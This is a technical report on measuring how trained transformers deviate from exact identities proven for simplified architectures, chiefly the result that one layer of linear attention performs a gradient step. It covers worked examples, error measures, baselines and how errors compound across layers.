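# Measuring how far trained transformers deviate from identities proven for simplified versions

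## The identities and what a full transformer adds to them

A transformer is a neural network that maps a sequence of tokens to an output at each position. In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words and the output is a set of probabilities for the next token; in small experiments, a token may just be a pair of numbers. Nearly every current large language model is a transformer with billions of trained parameters, and nobody can write a compact formula for what such a network computes. But people have proved exact results for simplified versions of the architecture. The best-known result is from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), which showed that a single attention layer, with one nonlinear operation left out, can exactly reproduce one step of gradient descent (the standard way to fit a model to data by repeated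 small corrections) on the examples in its prompt.

In this report, an *identity* is an equation showing that a network computes exactly what a known method computes. The *simplified variant* is the reduced architecture for which the identity is proven. A *full model* is a trained transformer with all its usual parts. The *deviation* is the measured difference between what the identity predicts and what the full model does, on stated inputs and in a stated metric.

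Deviation matters because people want to use the identities to explain models that the proofs don't cover. Von Oswald and colleagues, for example, hypothesized that in-context learning in language models comes from mechanisms similar to theirs, but they expected their results on simplified transformers to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". How much they explain is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what the proof leaves out.

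### The parts of a transformer block

At each token position $i$ a transformer keeps a running vector $h_i$, the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to this vector twice, once from attention and once from a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for layer $\ell$ as

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta^{\text{att}}_{\ell} + \Delta^{\text{MLP}}_{\ell}.$$

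After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which produces one number, a *logit*, for each item in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The additions in the residual stream are linear, so the nonlinearity inside a layer comes from the two terms it adds.

Attention moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three trained matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q h_i$, a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V h_i$. The *attention score* between positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product

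$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j .$$

The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(s_{im}/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. What the layer adds to the residual stream is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a projection matrix $P$:

$$\Delta^{\text{att}}_i = P \sum_j a_{ij} v_j .$$

Real layers run several such units, called *heads*, in parallel and add their outputs. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that the four matrices work in pairs. The scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, and the output depends on the value and projection matrices only through theirs. Two networks with quite different individual matrices can therefore compute the same function.

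*Linear attention* uses the scores directly as weights:

$$\Delta^{\text{lin}}_i = P \sum_j s_{ij} v_j .$$

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) compares linear and softmax attention, which differ only in the softmax and the division by $\sqrt{d}$. Without the softmax, the weights can be negative and can sum to any value. Doubling every score doubles the output of linear attention, whereas softmax attention shifts its weight toward the positions that already had the highest scores. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) uses linear attention and describes it as a common proxy in theoretical work on in-context computation.

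The output of linear attention is linear in the scores, and in the query vector if the other tokens stay fixed. Despite its name, it isn't linear in the whole prompt, because it multiplies a value, a key and a query, so doubling every token vector multiplies the output by eight.

The MLP works on each position separately. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

$$\Delta^{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}} h),$$

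where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry of the vector. In the two-layer transformer of *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), a fairly typical design, $g$ is the GELU, a smooth function that pushes most negative inputs close to zero, and the MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream. Without $g$ the two matrices would collapse into one.

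Layer normalization is easy to overlook. Modern transformers apply it to the residual vector before each attention layer and each MLP:

$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu(h)}{\sigma(h)} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The only source of nonlinearity is $\sigma(h)$. Ferrando and colleagues note that if $\sigma$ were constant, the operation would be an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that one could absorb into the next layer's weights. Some language models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

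### In-context learning

If a language model is given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, it will often supply the French, even though its weights haven't changed. This improvement at a task because of examples in the prompt is called *in-context learning* (ICL).

Translation is hard to analyze, so theorists mostly study ICL on linear regression. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, use a typical setup. For each prompt, they draw a new hidden weight vector $w$, generate inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i = w^\top x_i$ plus noise, and give the network these pairs followed by one unlabeled input. Because $w$ changes with every prompt, memorizing it during training doesn't help, and the network has to infer it from the prompt. Textbook methods also exist for this problem, so researchers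 can compare the network with them.

### One layer of linear attention as one gradient step

Begin with gradient descent. Take a linear model $y = Wx$ with starting weights $W_0$ and $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The squared-error loss is

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 ,$$

and one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

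For a new input $x_q$, the query, the prediction moves from $W_0 x_q$ to $(W_0 + \Delta W)x_q$. Written out, the change is

$$\Delta W x_q = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

This sum over the examples already looks like linear attention, because each term is one example's prediction error vector times the dot product between that example and the query. The remaining step is to find matrices that turn the errors into values and the dot products into attention scores.

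Von Oswald and colleagues put each example into a single token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The query token is $e_q = (x_q, -W_0 x_q)$, with the starting prediction, sign reversed, in the place of the missing label. Their matrices, in block form, are

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix (an unfortunate clash of names). The rest is substitution.

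1. $W_K$ and $W_Q$ keep the $x$ part of a token and erase the $y$ part. The key of example $i$ is $(x_i, 0)$ and the query vector is $(x_q, 0)$, so their attention score is $x_i \cdot x_q$.
2. $W_V$ turns example $i$ into the value $(0,\; W_0 x_i - y_i)$, which is the model's prediction error on that example.
3. Linear attention multiplies each value by its score, adds the results and multiplies by $\eta/N$. Comparison with the formula for $\Delta W x_q$ shows that the total is $(0,\; -\Delta W x_q)$.
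4. The residual connection adds this to the query token. Its last entry goes from $-W_0 x_q$ to $-(W_0 + \Delta W) x_q$.
5. Multiplying that entry by $-1$ gives $(W_0 + \Delta W) x_q$, the prediction after one gradient step.

There is no approximation anywhere in the chain, and it holds for any examples, any query and any learning rate.

A case small enough to do by hand has two examples with $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (2, 3)$, a starting weight $W_0 = 0$, a learning rate of 0.1 and the query 3. Gradient descent gives $\Delta W = \frac{0.1}{2}(2 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 2) = 0.4$, so the new prediction is $0.4 \cdot 3 = 1.2$. On the attention side the tokens are $(1, 2)$, $(2, 3)$ and $(3, 0)$. The query's scores with the two examples are 3 and 6, and the $y$ entries of the values are $-2$ and $-3$. The weighted sum is $3 \cdot (-2) + 6 \cdot (-3) = -24$. Multiplied by $0.1/2$ that becomes $-1.2$, and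 after the change of sign the output is again 1.2. (The best-fitting line through the origin has slope 1.6 and would predict 4.8, so a single step at this learning rate covers a quarter of the distance.)

The layer also updates the example tokens. Their labels go from 2 and 3 to 1.6 and 2.2, which are the errors that remain after the first step. A forward pass can't change any weights, so the construction keeps the linear model fixed and changes the data instead. Because the new labels are the remaining errors, a second identical layer acts as a second gradient step, adding 0.3 to the implied weight and bringing the prediction to 2.1. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. With suitably sparse matrices, $L$ layers of linear attention equal $L$ steps of *preconditioned* gradient descent,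 in which a matrix multiplies each gradient so that different directions can have different step sizes.

### The conditions attached to the identity

Several details of the construction are easy to lose when someone carries the result over to another model.

The query token must not appear among the keys and values. In the worked example, including it would not affect the first layer, because the query's $y$ entry is 0 and so its value is also zero. From the second layer on, the entry is $-1.2$, so the query would act as a training example with a made-up label. Ahn and colleagues exclude it with a mask built into the architecture. An ordinary language model has no such mask, so each position attends to itself.

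The identity requires each token to hold an input together with its label, but in natural-language prompts the label normally follows the input as separate tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one earlier attention layer, linear or softmax, can copy neighbouring tokens into one if the tokens carry position information. The identity then applies to the next layer.

The effect of a given learning rate depends on whether the loss sums or averages the squared errors. Mahankali and colleagues give essentially the same construction for $W_0 = 0$, but they sum the errors, while von Oswald and colleagues average them. With the summed loss, a learning rate of 0.1 in the worked example would give 2.4. Anyone comparing a network's output with "one gradient step" has to choose a convention first, because otherwise an apparent error of a factor of $N$ may only reflect the difference between the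 two losses.

The matrices are also not unique. Multiplying $PW_V$ by any nonzero number and dividing the query-key product by the same number leaves the layer's output unchanged. A trained layer can therefore implement the gradient step exactly with raw weights that are very different from the ones above.

The largest gap is between what weights can implement and what training finds. Von Oswald and colleagues prove only that suitable matrices exist. For one layer of linear attention, Mahankali and colleagues prove that if the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, every set of weights that minimizes the training loss implements one gradient step from zero. Under mild symmetry assumptions, they find the same when the labels come from a nonlinear function. The layer still takes a gradient step for linear regression, presumably because it can't implement anything better. Ahn and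 colleagues show that when inputs vary more in some directions than in others, a preconditioned step reaches the minimum. All of these theorems concern the simplified variant.

### What the missing parts would do to the example

In the worked example, linear attention weights the two examples 1 to 2, in proportion to their scores of 3 and 6. Restoring the softmax, without the $\sqrt{d}$ scaling and with the constructed weights unchanged, would weight them at about 1 to 20.

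Layer normalization can make different tokens identical. The token $(1, 2)$ has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it becomes $(-1, 1)$. The token $(2, 3)$ has mean 2.5 and the same standard deviation, so it also becomes $(-1, 1)$, and no attention layer could recover the slope from the two normalized examples. This is an artefact of two-dimensional tokens, and a residual stream with thousands of entries loses far less. But normalization still discards the length of a vector, and the gradient step depends on lengths.

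An MLP after the attention layer would add a nonlinear function of the query token to the same entry that holds the prediction. Changing that entry's sign would then no longer be enough to recover the prediction.

None of this shows how large the deviation is in a trained full model. The softmax, the MLP and the normalization are all present during training, which may produce weights that keep the effects of these components small, or that let the model use them to do better than a gradient step.

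### Two other families of exact results

The second family concerns *attention-only* transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, remove the MLPs, ignore layer normalization and fold the biases into the weights. They then run the model once, record the attention weights, and hold them fixed at those values. With the weights fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the product of layers expands into a sum over paths from input to output. If each layer has one head that multiplies the stream by a matrix, $A_1$ in the first layer and $A_2$ in the second, the output is

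$$W_U(I + A_2)(I + A_1)h = W_U h + W_U A_1 h + W_U A_2 h + W_U A_2 A_1 h .$$

The four terms are the direct path, the two paths through a single head, and the path through both heads. The softmax still enters indirectly, since it produced the recorded weights, but the equation doesn't show how those weights would change with a different prompt.

The third family consists of linear models, but a model can be linear in its inputs without being linear in its weights, or the reverse. A *deep linear network* is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, study networks such as $y = W_2 W_1 x$, whose layers could be replaced by a single matrix. Depth therefore adds nothing to what such a network can represent. It does change how the network learns, as *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) also stresses, because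 the weights multiply each other and make the training equations nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues solve these equations exactly for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and specially aligned starting weights. Under these conditions, the network learns each independent input-output pattern along an S-shaped curve, and stronger patterns are learned first.

A model can also be linear in its *weights*, like $y = w \cdot \phi(x)$ with a fixed but possibly very nonlinear function $\phi$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, obtain such a model from an ordinary network by keeping only the first-order term in the change of the weights $\theta$:

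$$f^{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Under squared error and continuous-time gradient descent, the linearized network's training has a closed-form solution. The errors on the training examples at time $t$ are $e^{-\eta \Theta t}$ times the initial errors, where the matrix $\Theta$, the *tangent kernel*, contains the dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs for each pair of training examples. The original network follows this solution exactly only in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

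The table lists the simplifications each result requires. It leaves out identities that keep the softmax, such as the exact match with normalized gradient descent in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026).

| Family | Exact result | Parts of the full model removed or held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention (von Oswald and colleagues) | One layer changes the query's output as one gradient step on squared error would | Removed: softmax and score scaling, MLP, layer normalization, biases, the query's own key and value |
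| Attention-only (Elhage and colleagues) | The logits are a sum over paths, each linear in the tokens | Removed: MLPs, layer normalization. Held fixed: attention weights, at their values on one input. Biases folded into other weights |
| Deep linear network (Saxe and colleagues) | The whole map is one matrix product; the training course is solvable for special inputs and starting weights | Removed: attention, layer normalization and the MLP's nonlinear function |
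| Model linear in its weights (Lee and colleagues) | The training course under squared error has a closed form | Removed: every effect of a weight change beyond first order. Held fixed: the gradients, at their starting values. Nonlinearity in the inputs stays |

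## Setting up the comparison: claim, quantity, error measure and controls

The statement that transformers learn in context by gradient descent can stand for three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that some weights exist for which the identity holds. A proof can establish this without training a network. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues is such a proof, and newer ones cover other losses. For example, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) constructs a transformer that runs gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting categories. One step of the construction is exact only for idealized "hard" attention, but softmax attention can approximate it arbitrarily closely on a finite set of inputs.

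A stronger claim is that training on the task finds such weights. This can be tested by training networks, for example on regression prompts, and examining the trained networks. The training target alone doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, a layer trained to imitate a gradient descent teacher instead learned normalized gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before taking the step.

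The claim that people usually care about is that ordinary pretraining, meaning next-token prediction on large amounts of text, produces such weights.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, split this territory into two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 covers every transformer that comes out of self-supervised pretraining and every well-defined task, and asserts that ICL in such a model is equivalent to gradient descent. Hypothesis 2 asserts only that, for a given task, suitable weights exist. By equivalence they mean that the model with examples $S$ in its prompt gives the same output as the model that gradient descent has updated on $S$, with no examples in the prompt:

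$$M_{\Theta_0}(S, x) = M_{\Theta_S}(x) \quad \text{for all examples and all queries } x .$$

One hand-built network is enough to establish Hypothesis 2 for a task, but no number of them would establish Hypothesis 1. Networks trained on regression prompts also provide little support for Hypothesis 1, because they train only on input-label pairs from the same family of tasks used to test them, and pretraining text is very different. A single pretrained model that fails on a single task refutes Hypothesis 1 but not Hypothesis 2, and some pretrained models might still do something close to gradient descent on some tasks. Shen and colleagues concede that Hypothesis 1 may be too strong, so their finding that ICL and fine-tuning behave differently in LLaMA-7B is better evidence against a universal equivalence than against a partial one.

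Hypothesis 2 also puts hand-built and task-trained weights together, although they belong to different claims.

The term "gradient descent" is also ambiguous. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that in work on regression the term usually refers to gradient steps on a small model implicit in the activations, such as the matrix $W$ of the previous section. In other work it refers to fine-tuning the transformer itself. The two meanings lead to different numerical predictions, so a testable claim has to specify the loss, the parameters updated, the number of steps and the learning rate.

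### What to compare

Different methods can produce the same output, so comparing outputs, the obvious quantity, may not distinguish them. In the worked example with $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (2, 3)$, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 makes one gradient step from zero give a slope of 1.6, which is exactly the least-squares solution. On this prompt, a network that takes one gradient step and a network that solves the regression outright agree on every query. If both inputs are doubled and the labels stay the same, the gradient step gives a slope of 3.2 and least squares gives 0.8. A test set therefore needs to include prompts on which the rival methods disagree.

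Derivatives with respect to the query $x_q$ carry more information than predictions. If the prediction is $w \cdot x_q$, its derivative is $w$, so comparing derivatives compares the two fitted models and not just their predictions for one query. Von Oswald and colleagues record the distance between predictions, the distance between derivatives and the cosine similarity of the derivatives, averaged over 10,000 validation tasks. They warn that a model could agree closely on all three and still use a different algorithm, so they also rescale the inputs, apply the trained layer repeatedly and average its weights with the constructed ones. In a full model the prediction is nonlinear in $x_q$, and the derivative describes it only near one query. A language model's query is a string of discrete tokens, so one has to differentiate with respect to the embedding vectors.

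If the trained weights matched the construction, the two would agree on every input, at least for the simplified variant. A mismatch in the individual matrices proves little, since only the products $W_Q^\top W_K$ and $PW_V$ matter, up to a rescaling. Shen and colleagues calculate that at LLaMA's size more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, and they find the real matrices far less sparse. This rules out those exact matrices but not the computation, because rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill those zeros without changing what a linear attention layer computes.

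Their objection to the projection matrix is harder to answer. The matrix equals $\frac{\eta}{N} I$, which depends on the number of examples $N$, whereas a trained layer has one fixed matrix for every prompt. Doubling the number of examples therefore doubles the layer's effective learning rate for the averaged loss, so anyone who varies $N$ in an experiment has to specify whether the reference method's learning rate varies too.

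Finally, one can compare internal updates layer by layer, where the update is the activation with examples in the prompt minus the activation without them. Raw activations are misleading because they share a large common part. Suppose the activation without examples is $(10, 0)$, that examples in the prompt change it to $(10, 1)$, and that fine-tuning changes it to $(10, -1)$. The raw vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even though the two updates point in opposite directions. A poor match in each layer is also ambiguous, because the model might do the predicted computation in other layers or spread it over several. Deutch and colleagues therefore say that low scores on their layerwise measures don't exclude a looser correspondence.

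### Error measures

Let $p_i$ be the vector that the identity predicts for input $i$, and let $m_i$ be the vector measured in the full model. The mean of $m_i$ over the inputs is $\bar m$. When the identity predicts probabilities, let $\pi$ be the full model's distribution over the next token $v$ and $\hat\pi$ the predicted one. $L$ is the average cross-entropy loss on a text.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score | Main weakness |
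|---|---|---|---|
| Relative L2 error | $\dfrac{\lVert p - m \rVert}{\lVert m \rVert}$ | 0 | Doesn't separate wrong direction from wrong length |
| Cosine similarity | $\dfrac{p \cdot m}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$ | 1 | Ignores length |
| Explained variance | $1 - \dfrac{\sum_i \lVert m_i - p_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert m_i - \bar m \rVert^2}$ | 1 | A few large errors can dominate |
| Normalized mean absolute error (for single numbers) | $100\% \times \dfrac{\sum_i \lvert p_i - m_i \rvert}{\sum_i \lvert m_i \rvert}$ | 0% | Hides errors on cases with small true values |
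| KL divergence | $\sum_v \pi(v) \log \dfrac{\pi(v)}{\hat\pi(v)}$ | 0 | Gives little weight to tokens that the full model finds unlikely |
| Increase in loss | $L_{\text{changed}} - L_{\text{full}}$ | 0 | Gains and losses cancel |

Cosine similarity is popular in this literature, but it can make a bad prediction look perfect. If the measured update is $(3, 4)$ and the predicted one is $(6, 8)$, the cosine is 1, yet the relative L2 error is 100%, the same as for predicting no update at all. A prediction of $(4, 3)$ has a lower cosine, 0.96, but a relative error of only 28%.

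The logit lens multiplies an internal activation by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it favours, without properly accounting for layer normalization. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checks this method against direct interventions on selected MLP neurons and finds that the summed effects differ only in magnitude. That is good enough for identifying which tokens a neuron promotes, but it wouldn't be enough to support the claim that a layer performs a gradient step of a certain size.

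The learning rate is a free parameter, so fitting it can absorb an error in the length of $p$, but not an error in its direction. If the cosine is $c$, the best possible rescaling of $p$ leaves a relative L2 error of $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, so even a cosine of 0.9 leaves an error of 44%. The fitting also has to use separate data from the comparison. Von Oswald and colleagues choose the reference learning rate on one set of 10,000 tasks, then compare predictions on validation tasks. When they move to five layers, they give the reference method ten additional parameters, which makes a close match weaker evidence than it would be with one.

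Explained variance compares the identity's errors with those from always predicting the mean. It's negative when the identity does worse than the mean. If the mean weren't subtracted, an identity could score well by predicting a large vector that is the same for every input.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, use normalized mean absolute error to compare a linearized estimate of each attention head's effect with its actual effect. They divide the average error by the average effect, rather than averaging the ratios for individual samples, because the error didn't scale with the effect. This choice can greatly change the result. For example, with actual effects of 1 and 0.001 and an error of 0.1 on each, the ratio of the averages is about 20%, while the average of the ratios is about 5,000%.

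The last two measures in the table are easy to confuse. KL divergence measures how far the predictions have moved, and the increase in loss measures whether they have become worse. For example, with a two-word vocabulary, the full model might give each word a probability of 0.5 while the simplified one gives 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If both words are equally frequent, the loss also rises by 0.51. But if the first word is correct about 73% of the time, the average loss doesn't change, even though the KL divergence is still 0.51. In general the two measures coincide only when the full model's probabilities are the true ones. A small increase in loss shows that a removed component wasn't much needed for predicting that text, but it can't show that the simplified model computes the same thing.

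### A floor and a ceiling for the score

A cosine similarity of 0.2 between predicted and measured updates might be impressive or worthless, depending on the score that would arise if the identity explained nothing.

The simplest baseline is the cosine between two random vectors. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, this is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is far above chance. This is a weak test, though, because two procedures that run the same network on related inputs tend to change its activations in related ways, whatever algorithm is involved.

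Deutch and colleagues therefore use an untrained network with the same architecture as a control. It has no learned ability to use examples, so any similarity between its "ICL" updates and its fine-tuning updates must come from the architecture, the data or the metric. On attention-output updates, untrained networks scored about as high as trained ones. Deutch and colleagues also add an intermediate baseline, a network that keeps the trained embeddings and layer normalizations while all other parameters are random. One could also pair each measured update with the prediction for a different prompt. If the score barely falls, the match mostly reflects what the prompts have in common and depends very little on the examples in each one.

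The metric itself can raise the floor. Suppose an experimenter scales every activation to length one before subtracting the baseline. Let $z$ be the activation without examples, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two unrelated random updates, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, with squared length $3\lVert z \rVert^2$. Then $z + r$ and $z + r'$ both have length $2\lVert z \rVert$. After scaling and subtraction, the first update is

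$$\frac{z + r}{2\lVert z \rVert} - \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} = \frac{r - z}{2\lVert z \rVert},$$

and the second is the same with $r'$ in place of $r$. Both now contain $-z$, and their cosine similarity is $\lVert z \rVert^2 / 4\lVert z \rVert^2 = 0.25$. As Deutch and colleagues observe in giving this calculation, pure noise scores well here. Subtracting first and scaling afterwards brings it back to zero.

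A score can also fall short of perfect for reasons unrelated to the identity. The cleanest check is to run the whole measurement on a network for which the identity holds exactly, such as the hand-built linear attention layer, where any remaining error comes from rounding or a bug. In a similar check by Baroni and colleagues, their linearized estimate is off by about 49% in GPT-2 Small and by exactly 0% in a version without layer normalization.

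A pretrained model can be compared with itself under a change that should be harmless. Shen and colleagues reorder the examples and count how many of the ten most probable next tokens stay the same. This overlap between two runs of ICL is the baseline for judging the overlap between ICL and fine-tuning. However, gradient descent on the whole batch gives the same result for every order, so it cannot reproduce a model whose output depends on order. If the model outputs $m_A$ for one order and $m_B$ for another, a single prediction $p$ must miss at least one of them by $\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert / 2$ or more. The model's sensitivity to order therefore lowers the baseline and is also a deviation that no choice of learning rate can remove.

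If the experiment involves retraining, the control needs the same retraining. Baroni and colleagues removed normalization from GPT-2 Small, and the resulting model had a loss of 3.080 on the OpenWebText validation set. The removal involved 300 steps of fine-tuning. A copy fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its normalization intact had a loss of 3.013, so removing normalization raised the loss by 0.067. If the control were the original model, which has a loss of 3.101, the removal would appear to have lowered the loss.

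Once the floor and ceiling are known, one can report where the score falls between them. If the floor is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.9, a score of 0.3 is less than a tenth of the way from floor to ceiling.

### How errors grow through the layers

An identity that is nearly right for one layer can be badly wrong for a stack of them. Let $F$ be a layer of the full model and $G$ its simplified counterpart, both including the residual connection. The full model computes $h_{\ell+1} = F(h_\ell)$, the identity predicts $\hat h_{\ell+1} = G(\hat h_\ell)$, and the error at layer $\ell$ is $e_\ell = \lVert h_\ell - \hat h_\ell \rVert$. Adding and subtracting $F(\hat h_\ell)$ gives

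$$e_{\ell+1} \le \lVert F(h_\ell) - F(\hat h_\ell) \rVert + \lVert F(\hat h_\ell) - G(\hat h_\ell) \rVert \le K e_\ell + d .$$

$K$ is a *Lipschitz constant* of the full layer, a number such that the layer never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of $K$. From here on, $d$ is the largest difference between the two layers when both receive the same input. If the error starts at zero, it is at most $d$ after one layer, $Kd + d$ after two, and after $L$ layers

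$$e_L \le d\,(1 + K + \dots + K^{L-1}) = d\,\frac{K^L - 1}{K - 1} \qquad (K \neq 1).$$

For 24 layers with $K = 1.1$ and $d = 0.01$, the power $1.1^{24}$ is about 9.85 and the bound is $0.01 \times 8.85 / 0.1$, or about 0.885. If the activations have length 1, a discrepancy of 1% per layer could grow to nearly the size of the signal. The first layer's error contributes about nine times as much to the bound as the last layer's. The bound is very sensitive to $K$, rising from 0.24 for $K = 1$ to 3.9 for $K = 1.2$.

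The measured error may be much smaller, mainly because a valid $K$ has to cover the worst possible input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and so no valid $K$, when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Layer normalization keeps the inputs bounded in practice, but the constant can still be big. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, for attention with an identity value matrix, it is at least $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ for prompts of $n$ tokens, up to a length limit that real prompts for GPT-2 and BERT (an older language model) never reach. With 1,000 tokens that is about 16, and putting $K = 16$ into the 24-layer formula gives a bound above $10^{25}$, which is too large to be useful. For a prompt of identical tokens, the same attention layer has a *local* constant of exactly 1, where the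 local constant is the most the layer can stretch a tiny change around that one input.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* measures the local constant on real text for attention layers in BERT and GPT-2. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's matrix of derivatives and its transpose, so that the vector converges to the direction the layer stretches most. Even this figure is pessimistic, because the actual error may not point in that direction. The derivation also assumes that the errors from all layers point in the same direction. If the 24 contributions in the example were instead perpendicular to each other at the output, they would add up to about 0.21, even with the maximum stretch at every layer. That would have to be measured, and it may not hold, because the same missing softmax might push every layer in a similar direction.

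When the layers carry out gradient descent, the method itself can limit the accumulated error. In the worked example with a learning rate of 0.1, each step shrinks any existing error in the slope by a factor of 0.75. With $K = 0.75$ and $d = 0.01$, the total error never exceeds 0.04, however many layers there are. *Diffusion Transformers for Imputation* (2025) proves a bound of this type for a transformer that approximates gradient steps. After enough steps, the error is at most $(\kappa + 3)/2$ times the error of a single step, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) likewise finds that approximate steps of Newton's method, which also uses second derivatives, converge to an error proportional to that of a single step. In *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), $L +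 1$ attention layers approximate $L$ gradient steps, with errors that grow linearly in $L$ for convex losses (those with no separate valleys) and possibly exponentially for others.

An experiment can usefully measure the error in two ways. One run gives each simplified layer the full model's activations, which isolates the new error from that layer. The other feeds each simplified layer's output into the next, so the errors build up. A small final error in the second run can still be misleading, because a process that corrects its own errors will reach nearly the same answer even when its intermediate steps differ. Gradient descent and Newton's method, if run for long enough, both reach the same slope as a direct least-squares solution, so the three can be distinguished only by comparing intermediate layers.

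## When softmax attention is close to linear attention

The error bound in the previous section depends on how much a full layer and its simplified counterpart differ on the same input. Softmax attention approaches a linear map when the scores are small, or when the prompt is long and its tokens follow a Gaussian distribution. These conditions define the *near-linear regime*. Some heads in a model can be in this regime while others are not.

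Below, $s_i$ is the score between one fixed query and token $i$ after dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, and $N$ is the number of tokens the query attends to.

### Small scores

For small scores, $e^{s}$ is close to $1 + s$. The numerator of the softmax weight $a_i$ is then about $1 + s_i$ and the denominator about $N(1 + \bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the mean score. To first order, this gives

$$a_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\,(1 + s_i - \bar s).$$

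With $\bar v$ for the mean value vector, the weighted sum becomes

$$\sum_i a_i v_i \approx \bar v + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, v_i .$$

Linear attention with a factor of $1/N$ would give only $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i v_i$, so the softmax adds $\bar v$ and subtracts $\bar s\,\bar v$. The $\bar v$ term is an offset that is the same for every query. Subtracting $\bar s\,\bar v$ has the same effect as subtracting the mean input from every example before taking the gradient step.

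That subtraction can change the result a lot. In the running example with $x = (1, 2)$ and $y = (2, 3)$, one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 gives a slope of 0.4. The same step on the centred inputs $(-0.5, 0.5)$ gives 0.025. Even if something else in the network removed the offset, the softmax layer's slope would still be too small by a factor of 16 on this prompt. The two steps agree when the inputs average zero.

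The factor $1/N$, on the other hand, helps, because softmax weights shrink in proportion to $1/N$ by themselves. Shen and colleagues' objection to the fixed projection matrix therefore doesn't apply to a softmax layer when scores are small. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that softmax models trained on 40 examples kept improving on longer prompts, whereas linear attention needs explicit rescaling.

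The next term of the expansion gives the size of the error. Subtracting the mean from all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so one can assume $\bar s = 0$. Keeping the squares then gives

$$a_i - \frac{1 + s_i}{N} \approx \frac{s_i^2 - \overline{s^2}}{2N},$$

where $\overline{s^2}$ is the mean of the squared scores.

For three tokens with scores $(0.1, 0, -0.1)$, the softmax weights are 0.3672, 0.3322 and 0.3006, and the linear approximation gives 0.3667, 0.3333 and 0.3000. The largest error is about 0.001. Only the weights' differences from a third depend on the query, and the largest of these is 0.034, so the error is about 3% of the largest query-dependent difference.

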